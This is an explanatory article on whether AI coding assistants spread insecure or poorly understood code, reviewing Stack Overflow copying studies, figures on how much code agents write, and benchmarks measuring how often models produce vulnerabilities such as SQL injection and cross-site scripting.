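# Whether AI coding assistants spread unexplained fixes and vulnerabilities through software

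## How code and its flaws travel between projects

An AI coding assistant is a tool built on a language model that writes or changes code on request. Some assistants complete a line or a function while a programmer types. Others, called coding agents, carry out a whole task, such as fixing a bug, by editing the files, running the tests and returning a finished change. Long before either kind existed, programmers copied code, mistakes included, mostly from forum answers and tutorials. The worry is that with assistants, people much more often accept code and fixes they cannot explain, and that this spreads security flaws from project to project.

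### Commits, packages and dependencies

Most projects keep their code in a folder called a repository and use a program called Git to record its full history. Each recorded change is called a commit and has an author, a date and a short message. On GitHub, the largest site that hosts repositories, someone who wants to change a project usually opens a pull request, which proposes one or more commits. The project's maintainers can comment on it, reject it, or merge it into the main code. People working alone often skip this step and commit directly.

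*Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents work in a loop. The model proposes an edit, a surrounding program applies it and returns results such as compiler errors or failed tests, and the model tries again until it marks the task complete. Some agents then write the commit and its message, or open the pull request. Many also label their work, typically with a line naming the agent as co-author, though users can turn this off.

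Most software includes code from other projects. A package is code published for others to use, and the packages a project uses are its dependencies. Developers list these dependencies in a file, along with the versions they accept, and a tool downloads them. Packages have dependencies too, so a project that lists ten packages can run code from hundreds.

### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

Suppose a web application keeps customers' invoices in one folder. A function takes a file name from the customer's request, joins it to the folder's path and returns the file. The programmer tests it with an invoice that exists, one that doesn't, and an empty name, and it behaves correctly each time. But the function never checks that the resulting path is still inside the invoice folder, and no test supplies a name that points elsewhere. A hostile user could supply one and read files that have nothing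 to do with invoices. Functional tests check that software does what its programmers want, so they can miss harmful things it also allows.

Security specialists call this pattern path traversal, and it is listed as CWE-22 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of software weakness. A weakness is a pattern that an attacker may or may not be able to use, depending on its setting, while a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use. The same line of code would be harmless if the file name always came from a fixed list inside the program.

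Because automated tools mostly find weaknesses, the statistics can include flaws that attackers could not exploit. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that GitHub sells, wrote a commit that stopped a system service by passing a line of text to the operating system's command interpreter. The code worked, but it carried a risk of command injection, in which outsiders insert their own commands. That risk existed only if user input reached the line, and the text in the published excerpt is constant. A developer later replaced the call with a safer form, in a commit that Copilot helped to write. A scanner would count the original as a security issue whether or not anyone could have exploited it.

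A reported vulnerability in a particular product can receive a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. Each CVE identifies an individual case, and thousands of them can share one CWE, which names the kind of flaw. Many CVEs also carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Analysts base the score on factors such as whether an attack works over a network, whether the attacker needs an account first, and how much data or control the attacker gains. A score of 9.0 or more is "critical". The base score describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is.

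A flaw gets a CVE only after someone finds and reports it. Small projects that few people examine can contain the same flaw for years without a CVE, so CVE counts are a poor guide to how far a flaw has spread.

### Three routes of spread

Copying is the oldest way that code and its flaws spread between projects. A programmer pastes a snippet, a short piece of example code, from a forum or tutorial into a project, and others paste the same snippet into theirs. Researchers have traced insecure Stack Overflow answers into working software, which is possible because the copied text stays largely unchanged. Even if people rename a few variables, tools that compare the structure of code can still match the copies to each other and to a source with an address and a date. Fixing the copies is harder than tracing them. If the forum's users correct the original answer, the copies keep the flaw until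 someone finds and fixes each one.

Regeneration can spread a flaw without any pasting between projects. Suppose two strangers ask an assistant for a function that serves files from a folder, and the model writes each of them a new one. Both functions may lack the check on the path, because the model that wrote them learned from the same body of public code. They may not share a single line, since models usually generate text with some randomness and adapt code to the files around it. A defender who finds the flaw in one project therefore can't find it in others by searching for the same text, or trace it to an original. The defender can instead search for the pattern with static analysis (checking code for known bad patterns without running it), then judge each hit in its own setting. The model's developer can train the next version to avoid the flaw, which helps future users but doesn't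 change the functions people have already accepted.

A project inherits a flaw when it depends on a package that contains it. A single flaw can reach a very large number of projects this way, but this route also has the best records, because the dependency file names the package and the version. Once the package's maintainers publish a corrected release, the projects downstream need only update, and programs such as Dependabot prompt them to do so. Dependabot's commits are so regular that Khosravani and Mockus (2026) used them to check their detection method in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*. They counted 475,379 Dependabot commits across 44,731 projects in a snapshot of public code from October 2025. When an AI assistant has generated nearly the same function for two projects, no comparable program could tell the owner of one that the other has been fixed.

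A flaw can also spread by more than one of these routes. An assistant can write a flawed function into a package, and every project that depends on the package then inherits the flaw. Some teams copy an entire package, including any flaws, into their own repository, where it no longer receives updates.

### Opacity

Code is opaque when it works but nobody responsible for it can explain the reasons behind it. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a student team in an entrepreneurship course whose code became opaque in eight weeks. Simple changes had begun to break things in unexpected places, and the students blamed messy code. When Storey talked it through with them, no one could say why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts should fit together, and nobody had written the reasons down.

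This example involves one team in one classroom, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. It does suggest that one might measure how opaque a piece of code is by asking whether anyone responsible for it can explain why it is written that way, and whether anyone can predict what a given change would do. Developers can check a prediction by making the change. Storey lists results that differ from what a developer expected among the reliable signs of what she calls cognitive debt, the gap between what a team understands about its software and what it needs to understand to work on it safely.

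A long-standing maintainer may predict a module's behaviour very well without knowing why its author chose a timeout of three seconds. Storey would call this intent debt, the loss of recorded goals and reasons. She separates it from cognitive debt, which is found in people's heads rather than in documents. She also points out that software development has never required one person to understand a whole system, only enough shared understanding across the team. A function is not opaque if even one of five colleagues can explain it, though it may become so when that colleague leaves.

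Asking developers whether they feel they understand their code is a weaker test. Storey cites psychological research by Shaw and Nave in which people who accepted AI output with little scrutiny grew more confident even when the output was wrong. She also warns against letting a model write the explanations, because a team can then have full documentation and still be unable to predict anything.

Code can be hard to understand without being insecure, and the invoice function above is vulnerable even though it takes only a minute to understand. Ordinary bugs can also persist despite being easy to understand. Liu and colleagues report that Copilot once replaced a number with a named constant it never defined, so the program failed when it reached that line. Any programmer could explain the fault at a glance, yet it stayed in the repository for more than three weeks. Code that is hard to understand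 can still contribute to insecurity indirectly, because people who don't know why it is written the way it is will struggle to notice a missing check or judge whether a proposed fix removes a flaw or only its symptom. An unexplained fix is a change that makes an error go away without anyone knowing why.

### Four links in the claim

The claim that assistants spread unexplained fixes and vulnerabilities is really a chain, and each link needs its own evidence:

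1. The assistant's suggestion contains a flaw.
2. Someone accepts it without understanding it.
3. The flaw survives in that project, or recurs in others by copying, regeneration or inheritance.
4. The checks that should catch it (review, tests, static analysis) miss it.

Researchers can find flaws in AI suggestions by giving models tasks and inspecting the output. These laboratory tests don't measure how often programmers accept flawed code, because a programmer may reject or repair a suggestion. Flawed AI-written code in a real repository shows that somebody accepted it and that it got past any checks the project had, but not whether that person understood it. Nor does it show that the flaw spread, since it may exist only in one abandoned hobby project.

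AI coding assistants could also spread vulnerabilities without spreading unexplained code, or the reverse. Vulnerabilities could spread through code that its owners understand well, in which case the problem would be a lack of security knowledge. Or projects could fill up with code that nobody can explain but that is no less secure than what people wrote before. People often present evidence for one half of the claim as if it proved both.

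### How much code assistants write

How much this matters depends on how much code passes through assistants. Published figures for 2026 range from under 7% to over 80%, mainly because they measure different things.

The broadest count comes from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity on its platform, whose totals generally include private as well as public repositories. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was 110 million pull requests, about six times the March number. Rojas (2026) explains in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the percentage covers only first drafts by agents that GitHub could detect. The figure is therefore a minimum for agent use, not a share of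 lines of code. People may have heavily rewritten some of those drafts before merging them, or rejected them.

Outsiders who can see only public traces detect less agent use. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), with data to 1 December, sampled the 1,990 most recent public pull requests and found signs of a coding agent in 17.8% of them. It also reports a share of 30.1% for October across the 32 programming languages it tracks, a wide gap for a single source. Its weekly counts for Copilot's agent and Google's Jules fell by 99% or more within four weeks. This seems more likely to reflect a break in detection than a sudden loss of nearly all users, so the 17.8% is probably too low.

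Khosravani and Mockus found that among 315,426 projects with at least one commit attributable to AI, such commits rose from 1.6% of activity (excluding conventional bots) in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Their more useful finding may be that a single detection method can miss most of an agent's commits. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a search for its official account found 28,154 commits in the October 2025 snapshot. Including signatures in commit messages raised the total to 850,157, thirty times as many. OpenAI's Codex is easier to detect through pull requests than through commits. An earlier census found 814,522 of its pull requests, while Khosravani and Mockus could attribute only 843 commits to it.

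Robbes and colleagues estimate that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by 21 February 2026. They count a project with one agent-written commit the same as a project written entirely by agents.

The highest figures for AI-written code come from AI companies' reports on their own codebases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before Claude Code launched in February 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) gives Google's figure for April 2026 as 75% of new code, generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous fall. Both companies sell these tools and use them more intensively than most, so their figures are a poor guide to a typical firm. The same article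 cites a survey by Sonar, a maker of code-checking software, in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. That figure is closer to ordinary practice, but it relies on respondents' impressions of their own work.

Nobody has a good count of the AI-suggested code that programmers accept in an editor and commit under their own names. In a snapshot from December 2024, Khosravani and Mockus found configuration files for Cursor, an AI-assisted code editor, in 28,909 projects, but no commits they could attribute to it. Cursor began signing commits in 2026, according to Amplifying, but much of the code written with assistants in other editors is still unmarked. Accepting suggestions in an editor is the use of assistants most like pasting code from a forum, and it leaves the least evidence of where the code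 came from.

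## Insecure code copied from Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site where programmers have posted problems and solutions since 2008. Many answers include a code snippet that works as soon as someone pastes it in. Readers can vote on answers, comment on them, edit them or post their own, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The archive of about 24 million questions and 35.8 million answers is public, so researchers can compare it with the code in real projects. Jallow and Bugiel (2025), in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, found 42 studies of security flaws or other faults in the site's snippets.

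### An experiment with four sources of help

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017), in *How Internet Resources Might Be Helping You Develop Faster but Less Securely*, describe an experiment they first published in 2016. They gave 54 people with some Android experience, most of them students, four tasks each in a half-built app, with 20 to 30 minutes per task. One task was to switch a connection to HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, when the server's certificate didn't match its address. A certificate is a signed statement of who runs a server. If an app doesn't check it properly, an attacker on the same network can pose as the server and read what the user sends. The other tasks were to store a login and password, share a function with the same developer's other apps, and make a button dial a support number. Every task had at least one secure solution and one insecure solution that worked, and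 the general instructions didn't mention security.

One group could use only the official Android documentation, another only Stack Overflow, and a third only two books. A fourth could use the whole web and the books. The researchers had checked that each source contained a secure solution to every task.

| Source allowed | Working solutions | Working and secure | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
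| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) | 3 |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) | 10 |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) | 10 |
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) | 17 |

The Stack Overflow group finished 67% of its tasks, while the documentation group finished 40%. The Stack Overflow group's working solutions were significantly less secure than those from the documentation and book groups. The difference in security between the Stack Overflow and free-choice groups was not statistically significant.

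The Stack Overflow and documentation groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group produced another 17 that worked but were insecure, while the documentation group mostly ran out of time or gave up on its other tasks. So using the forum doesn't seem to have reduced the number of secure solutions. It helped people finish tasks they would otherwise have failed, though often insecurely. The group using books did best, with 27 working and secure solutions, but only one person in the free-choice group opened a book.

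People with only the documentation or the books could often explain correctly what a secure solution needed, and some outlined one, but they couldn't turn it into working code. Several people in the Stack Overflow group could find code but didn't understand it. One scrolled through snippets and complained, "I do not understand this, and nobody explains it." Others knowingly used insecure code, including one participant who called a snippet "a very bad idea" and then used it. Insecure code can therefore get into a project through ignorance or haste, and the finished code looks the same in both cases.

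Participants who could choose their own sources read more pages of documentation than of Stack Overflow, but as the time limit approached they often pasted a snippet from the forum. The 14 participants who worked or had recently worked as programmers finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

According to the abstract of the original conference paper, *You Get Where You're Looking for*, participants opened 139 forum threads, of which only 17% contained secure snippets. The later article by Acar and colleagues gives the full breakdown. Only 41 of the threads were relevant to the tasks, and 20 of those contained working code. Seven of the 20 had only secure snippets, ten had only insecure ones, and three had both. The 17% is easy to misread because it is seven out of the 41 relevant threads rather than all 139. A fairer summary is that half of the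 relevant threads with working code had only insecure snippets.

This was a small laboratory study with an app that nobody would use. Before pasting the snippet, one participant remarked that you shouldn't do this in a real app, and might have been more careful at work. The researchers also surveyed 295 developers with apps in Google's store, and most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they did so the same way they looked up any other programming problem. However, fewer than 1% of the 50,000 developers they emailed replied.

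### Matching snippets to Android apps

In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for snippets from the forum to find out how much of this code reaches real products. They took nearly two million posts about Android from a March 2016 copy of the forum and kept the snippets that called libraries for encryption, secure connections or authentication. This left 4,019 snippets, of which 3,834 were distinct.

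Two reviewers then labelled by hand the 1,360 distinct snippets from answers, and a third helped settle disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only if pasting it into an app would create an obvious vulnerability, such as an outdated cipher, an encryption key written into the code, predictable "random" numbers or a certificate check that accepts any certificate. They counted a snippet as secure if its security depended on a value the developer still had to fill in. By this cautious standard, they labelled 420 snippets insecure.

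The researchers used these labels to train a classifier of a type known as a support vector machine. Their program split each snippet into tokens, the names and symbols that make up code, and gave each token a weight:

weight = (frequency in this snippet) × (a factor that shrinks as more snippets contain the token)

A word that appears in nearly all Java code, such as "return", gets a low weight, while the name of an obsolete cipher can get a high one. These weights turn each snippet into a long list of numbers, *x*. Training looks for a list of coefficients *w* and a constant *b* that make *w·x + b* positive for insecure snippets and negative for secure ones, with as wide a gap as possible between the two groups. The classifier uses only the tokens in a snippet, not what the code does. In the best of five test rounds, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure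 ones. When the researchers ran it on all 3,834 snippets, it marked 1,161 (30%) as insecure.

Searching the apps was harder, because developers publish apps in compiled form, which doesn't preserve the source text. The researchers translated both the snippets and the apps into a common intermediate form. For each function they drew a graph in which the points are instructions and a line connects two instructions if one uses data that the other produces. They cut each graph into pieces that share no data, then described each piece by counting its types of instruction and their connections. Two pieces, *X* and *Y*, matched if

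*J(X, Y)* = Σ min(*Xᵢ*, *Yᵢ*) / Σ max(*Xᵢ*, *Yᵢ*) ≥ 0.91

Suppose a piece of a snippet has the counts 10, 6 and 4, and a piece of an app has 10, 6 and 5. The smaller values add up to 20 and the larger to 21, so *J* is 0.95 and the pieces match. This allows for small changes, such as an extra instruction or a different order. Short snippets could match by chance, so the app's function also had to contain all of the snippet's constants (such as the name of a cipher) and calls to security libraries.

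The researchers found a match in 200,672 apps, 15.4% of the total, and an insecure match in 196,403, which is 97.9% of the apps with a match. The classifier had labelled 30% of the forum's security code insecure, and one snippet, found in 180,388 apps, accounts for most of the difference. It is an empty "trust manager", the component that decides which certificates an app accepts, and leaving it empty makes the app accept all of them. All the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941 apps, 3.4% of those searched. The most common insecure encryption snippet, in 18,000 apps, used a mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so reveals patterns in the data.

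It is much less certain that the apps' developers copied this code from the forum. The hardest case is the empty trust manager, which appears in 92% of the apps with an insecure match. Its functions contain no instructions, so there is no graph to compare, and the researchers instead looked for empty functions with the three names that a trust manager uses. Java's programming interface fixes those names, so a developer who wrote an empty trust manager without ever seeing the forum would also produce a match. The match shows that the app has the flaw but is almost no evidence of where the code came from.

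Far more apps matched a snippet from a question (198,347) than one from an answer (40,786). People who ask questions usually post code they already have and can't get working, so some of it may have been in an app before it was on Stack Overflow. Other matches could come from a library the developer included in the app, which would make them cases of inheritance.

Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that the apps and the forum could both have taken code from another source. They consider this unlikely because developers rely so heavily on Stack Overflow and because the insecure snippets found in the most apps also had more views. Among answers, the most-copied quarter averaged 11,915 views and the least-copied quarter averaged 7,805. But a common problem would attract more readers to the forum and also lead more people to write the same bad solution on their own. The study is good evidence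 that nearly 200,000 apps contained security code of a kind that specialists already knew to be dangerous, but weaker evidence that the code came from Stack Overflow.

### C++ snippets on GitHub

Programmers sometimes leave a link to a forum answer in a comment next to the code they took from it, which is better evidence of copying than a similarity in code structure. Verdi, Sami and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples*, used these links to trace snippets into GitHub. C++ leaves much of the management of memory to the programmer, and small mistakes in managing it can be serious.

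The researchers collected 72,483 C++ snippets from answers that files on GitHub linked to. Most were duplicates, because the dataset stores a new copy of an answer's code whenever someone edits the answer. Removing the duplicates left 2,056 distinct snippets. Three reviewers with training in secure C++ flagged 498 of these as possibly vulnerable, and a second round of review narrowed these to 99 vulnerable snippets in 69 answers. About 5% of the distinct snippets were therefore vulnerable. Dividing 99 by 72,483 gives 0.14%, which greatly understates the rate because the larger number includes duplicates.

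The reviewers often disagreed about what counted as vulnerable. Their agreement before discussion was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and a larger group settled the cases by majority vote. The most common label was "bad coding practices", so many of the 99 are probably weaknesses rather than vulnerabilities.

For example, one answer with more than 174,000 views shows how to generate a random string. Its function writes the string's end marker one position past the length the caller asked for. If the caller hasn't reserved the extra space, the marker overwrites neighbouring memory. The function also uses an obsolete random number generator without first giving it a varying starting value, so the strings are predictable. This would be a serious problem if they were used as passwords, though it hardly matters for a test file.

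Verdi and colleagues counted 2,859 links from GitHub files to the 69 answers with vulnerable snippets. Their abstract describes this as the number of GitHub projects that reused the snippets, but a file can link to an answer and contain a corrected version of its code, or a different snippet from the same page. When the team searched the files for distinctive sequences from the flawed code, they found 287 that may contain it. In a test, the search was right about 79% of the time. Developers had fixed the flaw in 34 of the 287 files, and 253 still had it. The number of copies on GitHub could be much higher, because the study missed snippets pasted without a link.

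The team reported the flaws to the projects in 174 messages and got 15 replies. Nobody disputed the findings, but only two developers said they had fixed the code. Eight chose not to, saying nobody could exploit the flaw because their program would not be exposed online. Verdi and colleagues call this a dangerous assumption, since someone may later reuse the code in a different setting. The assumption may still have been correct for some of those eight programs.

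### Copies that miss the correction

People can copy an answer long before anyone corrects it. Jallow and Bugiel give the example of a C++ answer from January 2013 that contained three weaknesses. An edit in July 2020 fixed two of them.

Jallow, Schilling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution on Open-Source Software Security* that developers should watch a pasted snippet for updates, as they would any other dependency. To see whether developers do this, they searched 11,479 popular GitHub projects for outdated versions of 1.5 million snippets, then checked whether Stack Overflow users had since made security-related changes to those snippets. In a later summary of the results, Jallow and Bugiel said that changes on the forum harm developers who reuse one version of a snippet and don't track its security fixes.

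Dependabot prompts developers to update the packages they use, but pasted snippets had no similar tool. In a press release carried by the science news service idw, Jallow advised people who use snippets to "find a way to remember them", because they would have to check for updates themselves. Jallow hoped to build a tool that would check for them.

### Six studies repeated on newer data

Most studies of Stack Overflow use a copy of the site made on one date. Jallow and Bugiel repeated six of them on newer copies, mostly from June 2022, to check whether the findings held. Four gave significantly different results, though the changes went in different directions. In some cases the researchers also had to change the tools, which makes it harder to know how much of the difference came from changes in the site's content.

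Python answers became more secure, and this is the most convincing of the four results. The original study, by Rahman and colleagues, used data from 2018 and searched Python answers for functions that people are known to use insecurely. Jallow and Bugiel ran the original program on the original data and reproduced its results before switching to the newer data. The share of questions with at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%, and the share of accepted answers with an insecure snippet fell from 9.8% to 2.2%. But the number of insecure snippets rose in one category, code injection, from 2,319 to 5,734. In code injection, an attacker gets a program to run code of the attacker's choice.

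The security of C and C++ snippets on Stack Overflow got worse. Zhang and colleagues had run a static analysis tool called Cppcheck on the snippets and found weaknesses in 11,748 of them. Jallow and Bugiel found weaknesses in 30,254, an increase of 158%, while the number of snippets long enough to include grew by only 30%. They also found much weaker evidence that editing helps. Among weak snippets with a single revision, 3% had improved, compared with 30% in the original study. Among those with three or more revisions, 7% had improved, compared with 42% originally.

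Differences in method probably explain part of this change. Jallow and Bugiel dropped the step that recognised C++ because the program Zhang and colleagues had used for it was no longer available in the same version. Their rebuilt method flagged 15,724 answers in the 2018 data, where Zhang and colleagues had reported 11,235. For the 2022 data they also used a newer version of Cppcheck, which may detect more. One result improved, as they counted 7,679 weaknesses in the latest versions of the answers, down from 12,998. The original findings on C++ snippets therefore seem out of date, but the size of the deterioration is uncertain.

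The replication of DICOS, a tool for finding insecure snippets, is better evidence about the tool than about the forum. DICOS flags a post if its editing history suggests that someone has repaired a security problem, for example by replacing a risky function. Its developers, Hong and colleagues, reported that 91% of the posts it flagged were insecure. On newer data, this fell to 11%. DICOS also flagged 30,343 posts, up from 12,458, but with so few of them insecure, the increase doesn't show that insecure code became more common. Jallow and Bugiel attribute these changes to the forum. However, the published program had bugs and unfinished parts, and even on the original data it flagged 26,550 posts, more than twice the reported number.

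The JavaScript result has little to do with security, because 83% of the coding-rule violations that Campos and colleagues counted were matters of style, such as missing semicolons. The total rose from 5.6 million to 7.4 million. The original study claimed that every snippet had violations, but the replication found nine snippets, though only nine, without any.

The two studies whose findings held were both about cryptography in Java, and both came from Fischer's group, including the study of Android apps. The findings held only in a narrow sense. Jallow and Bugiel could not run the original classifier on new posts because it was not available and some of its components no longer worked. Instead, they took the snippets that Fischer and colleagues had already labelled and checked what had happened to them by September 2023. They could locate 2,370 of the 4,019 snippets from the 2017 study.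 Over seven years, edits had turned nine of them from insecure to secure, and most other edits were cosmetic. Among 16,343 snippets from the second study, eight labels changed in five years.

Jallow and Bugiel suspect that so few of the old snippets were fixed because it takes a specialist to notice a mistake in cryptography and know how to fix it. That would also fit the contrast with Python, where many of the flaws are a single well-known function call that any experienced programmer might recognise. The old snippets stayed about as bad as before. Nobody knows whether the newer ones are any better, and the number of answers on related topics grew by 88% after the first study.

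Neither Acar's experiment nor Verdi's study was among the six, because Jallow and Bugiel excluded work that relied on human participants or on reviewers judging each snippet by hand. They don't regard the older findings as wrong, but they advise treating any single figure as a measurement from one date. The 97.9% from 2016 should therefore be reported in the past tense.

### Comments, edits, votes and rival answers

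Code snippets on Stack Overflow come with other people's opinions of them, which in principle should help readers avoid bad ones. The evidence mostly suggests that this doesn't work well.

Votes, acceptance and reputation are poor guides to whether an answer is secure. In the study by Fischer and colleagues, secure answers had an average score of 4.8 and insecure ones 4.4, and the insecure answers had nearly twice as many views. Hong and colleagues found about the same share of insecure posts among accepted answers (1.7%) as among the rest (2.0%), and Rahman and colleagues found that users with high reputations were as likely as others to post insecure Python. People vote for code that solved their problem, and insecure code usually solves it.

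Commenters are better at spotting flaws than at stopping people from copying them. Readers had pointed out problems beneath the random-string answer, and others had posted warnings about the empty trust manager. Fischer and colleagues found that insecure snippets with a warning appeared in more apps than those without. This is probably because popular snippets attract both more copying and more comments, not because warnings encourage copying. Acar and colleagues similarly found that threads that discussed security had more votes. Warnings are easy to miss because they appear below the code, where someone in a hurry may never look, and the original poster is free to ignore them.

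An edit helps later readers more than a comment does because it changes the code they will copy. Jallow and Bugiel found that the average snippet receives 1.7 edits. They also used a keyword-based program to pick out comments and edits about security. About 3.1 million posts had at least one security-related comment, and 98,139 of those, roughly 3%, also had an edit whose description mentioned security. The true share is probably higher, since more than two-thirds of code edits had no description and some of the comments were probably false alarms, but the error would have to be very large for the true share to be high. In the replication of the C++ study, 81% of the weak snippets had never been revised.

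Comparing the answers in a thread can lead a programmer to more secure code only if the thread has both secure and insecure snippets. In Acar's experiment, three of the 20 relevant threads with working code had both. In each of the other 17, the snippets were either all secure or all insecure.

Python is the exception, since its insecure answers became much rarer between 2018 and 2022. The replication doesn't show whether people corrected old answers or wrote better new ones.

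Verdi and colleagues built a browser extension that warns Stack Overflow visitors about the flawed C++ snippets and suggests safer ones, and Fischer's group built a similar tool for cryptography. Jallow and Bugiel considered commenting on the thousands of weak snippets they had found but decided against it. A useful comment would need to explain the flaw and offer a fix, which they couldn't do at that scale, and posting automatic warnings in bulk would break the forum's rules. Some snippets were also insecure on purpose, because the question was about how a vulnerability works.

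### From the forum to assistants

Activity on Stack Overflow was falling before AI assistants were in wide use. Jallow and Bugiel found that monthly counts of new Java and JavaScript snippets peaked between 2013 and 2018 and have shrunk since, while C and C++ counts stayed fairly steady at a lower level. They suggest that people may now take their simple questions to AI tools, but this can't explain why the decline began, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Assistants may well have sped up the decline since then, but most of the data end in mid-2022, too early to measure by how much.

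It is difficult to count the questions that have moved from Stack Overflow to AI assistants, because conversations with assistants are private. The sharp growth in pull requests drafted by agents shows that programmers now get a great deal of code from models, but not how much of it they would once have looked up on the forum. Some of it replaces code they would have written themselves.

When a programmer asks an assistant instead of posting on Stack Overflow, the exchange doesn't produce a public page. Other people can't comment on the reply, correct it or post a better one, and the next person with the same problem gets a new reply instead of one that others have already tried. Stack Overflow's readers found many flaws, including some in its most popular answers, though they often failed to fix them. An assistant can explain its code or try again on demand, which the forum couldn't do,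 but the explanation and the second attempt come from the same model that wrote the code.

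## How often AI assistants write vulnerable code in tests

Researchers usually test whether a model writes secure code by giving it a programming task that has a safe solution and an unsafe one, without mentioning security. They then check which solution the model used, either with a static analysis tool or by running the code and attacking it. In 2026 the reported share of flawed code ranged from about a quarter to more than 80%, depending largely on the tasks and on how the researchers counted.

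### What a test looks like

Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) describes a simple test. Veracode, which sells security scanners, wrote a set of short functions and replaced part of each with a comment describing what the missing lines should do. For each task, the model received only the incomplete function and an instruction to fill the gap.

Suppose the comment asks for a database query that looks up a user by name. The model can paste the name straight into the text of the query, but then an attacker can type a "name" that the database will read as a command. This vulnerability is called SQL injection (CWE-89). The model can instead send the name separately, so that the database treats it only as data. Both versions find the right user when someone types an ordinary name. *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding*, the company's 2025 report, points out that a programmer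 can ask for such a query without saying which version to write, which leaves the choice to the model.

The test covers three other flaws. In cross-site scripting, a website puts one visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, and another visitor's browser may run it as code. In log injection, a user's text can forge entries in a program's log. The third is the use of a broken or outdated encryption algorithm. The test has five tasks for each of the four flaws in each of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python), 80 in total. Veracode left out a close relative of the flaw in the invoice function because the correct fix depends on which paths an application should allow, which can't be determined from one function.

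Veracode checks that the finished function compiles and then runs its own scanner on it, but doesn't test whether the function works. Scanners are fast and give consistent results, though they can flag harmless code and miss real flaws. The company chose these four flaws partly because its scanner detects them accurately. Other researchers run the code instead, with one set of tests for whether it works and another for whether an attack succeeds. These tests take longer to build, but a successful attack proves that someone can exploit the flaw, at least in the test program.

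In the best-known early study, from 2021, Pearce and colleagues at New York University gave GitHub Copilot 89 scenarios and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of its suggestions. A 2023 replication by Majdinasab and colleagues found about 27%, according to *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues, 2026). People still quote the 40% figure, but it describes an assistant several generations old. AppSec Santa's *AI Code Security Study 2026* (2026) tested six newer models on 89 everyday requests, such as building a login form or handling file uploads. The author scanned the 534 resulting samples with five tools and checked every finding. About one sample in four had a confirmed vulnerability.

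### Two ways to count

Some researchers report the share of all outputs that are secure. Others report the share that both work and are secure. The choice can change which model looks better, as in this invented example of two models that each attempt 100 tasks:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Works and is secure | 30 | 25 |
| Works but has the flaw | 60 | 25 |
| Broken, without the flaw | 10 | 40 |
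| Broken, with the flaw | 0 | 10 |
| **Secure share of all outputs** | **40%** | **65%** |
| **Share that works and is secure** | **30%** | **25%** |

Model B does much better on the first measure because so much of its code is broken. A broken function that never queries the database can't contain SQL injection, but nobody would keep it. Model A does better on the second measure only because more of its code works. Yet two-thirds of Model A's working code has the flaw, compared with half of Model B's, and this proportion matters most to a programmer who accepts any code that runs.

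### Veracode's results

In Veracode's newest results, announced on 29 October (Veracode, 2026), the models wrote secure code in 62% of tasks on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%. In July the average was 56%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led with 68%. The average in the first report, a year before that, was 55%. All these figures use the first measure, the share of outputs that are secure.

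Veracode calls the October result the first meaningful gain since 2025, though some of it may come from a different list of models, with 11 in July and 18 in October. The typical new model has improved, but the top score is about the same as it was a year ago. The announcement gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in October 2025. In a test of 80 tasks, one percentage point is less than one task.

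The results differ enormously by type of flaw. The October figures here come from Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a blog post that examines the update:

| Flaw | Secure, July 2026 | Secure, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption | 86.7% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82.5% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15.4% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12.4% | 12.6% |

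Vonk noticed that the four October rates average only 50.4%, far below the headline of 62%, and couldn't find an explanation. The July report has the same gap. It has 20 tasks for each flaw, so the average of its rates for each flaw would equal its headline rate if both covered the same models. They probably cover different models, because the 11 on the July leaderboard average 56%, exactly that report's headline figure, while the charts for each flaw include models released since 2023. The headline therefore seems to cover only the newest models, while the figures for each flaw seem to combine them with older ones, more than 100 in all.

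If so, the table can't show whether new models are improving, because it includes so many old results that the averages barely change. The headline is more informative. With equal numbers of tasks for each flaw, an average of 62% means that the new models' four pass rates add up to about 248. Even if those models made no mistakes with encryption and SQL injection, they must have passed about 24% of the other tasks. A model that scored 73% must have passed at least 46% of them. This assumes that the October test kept the July design.

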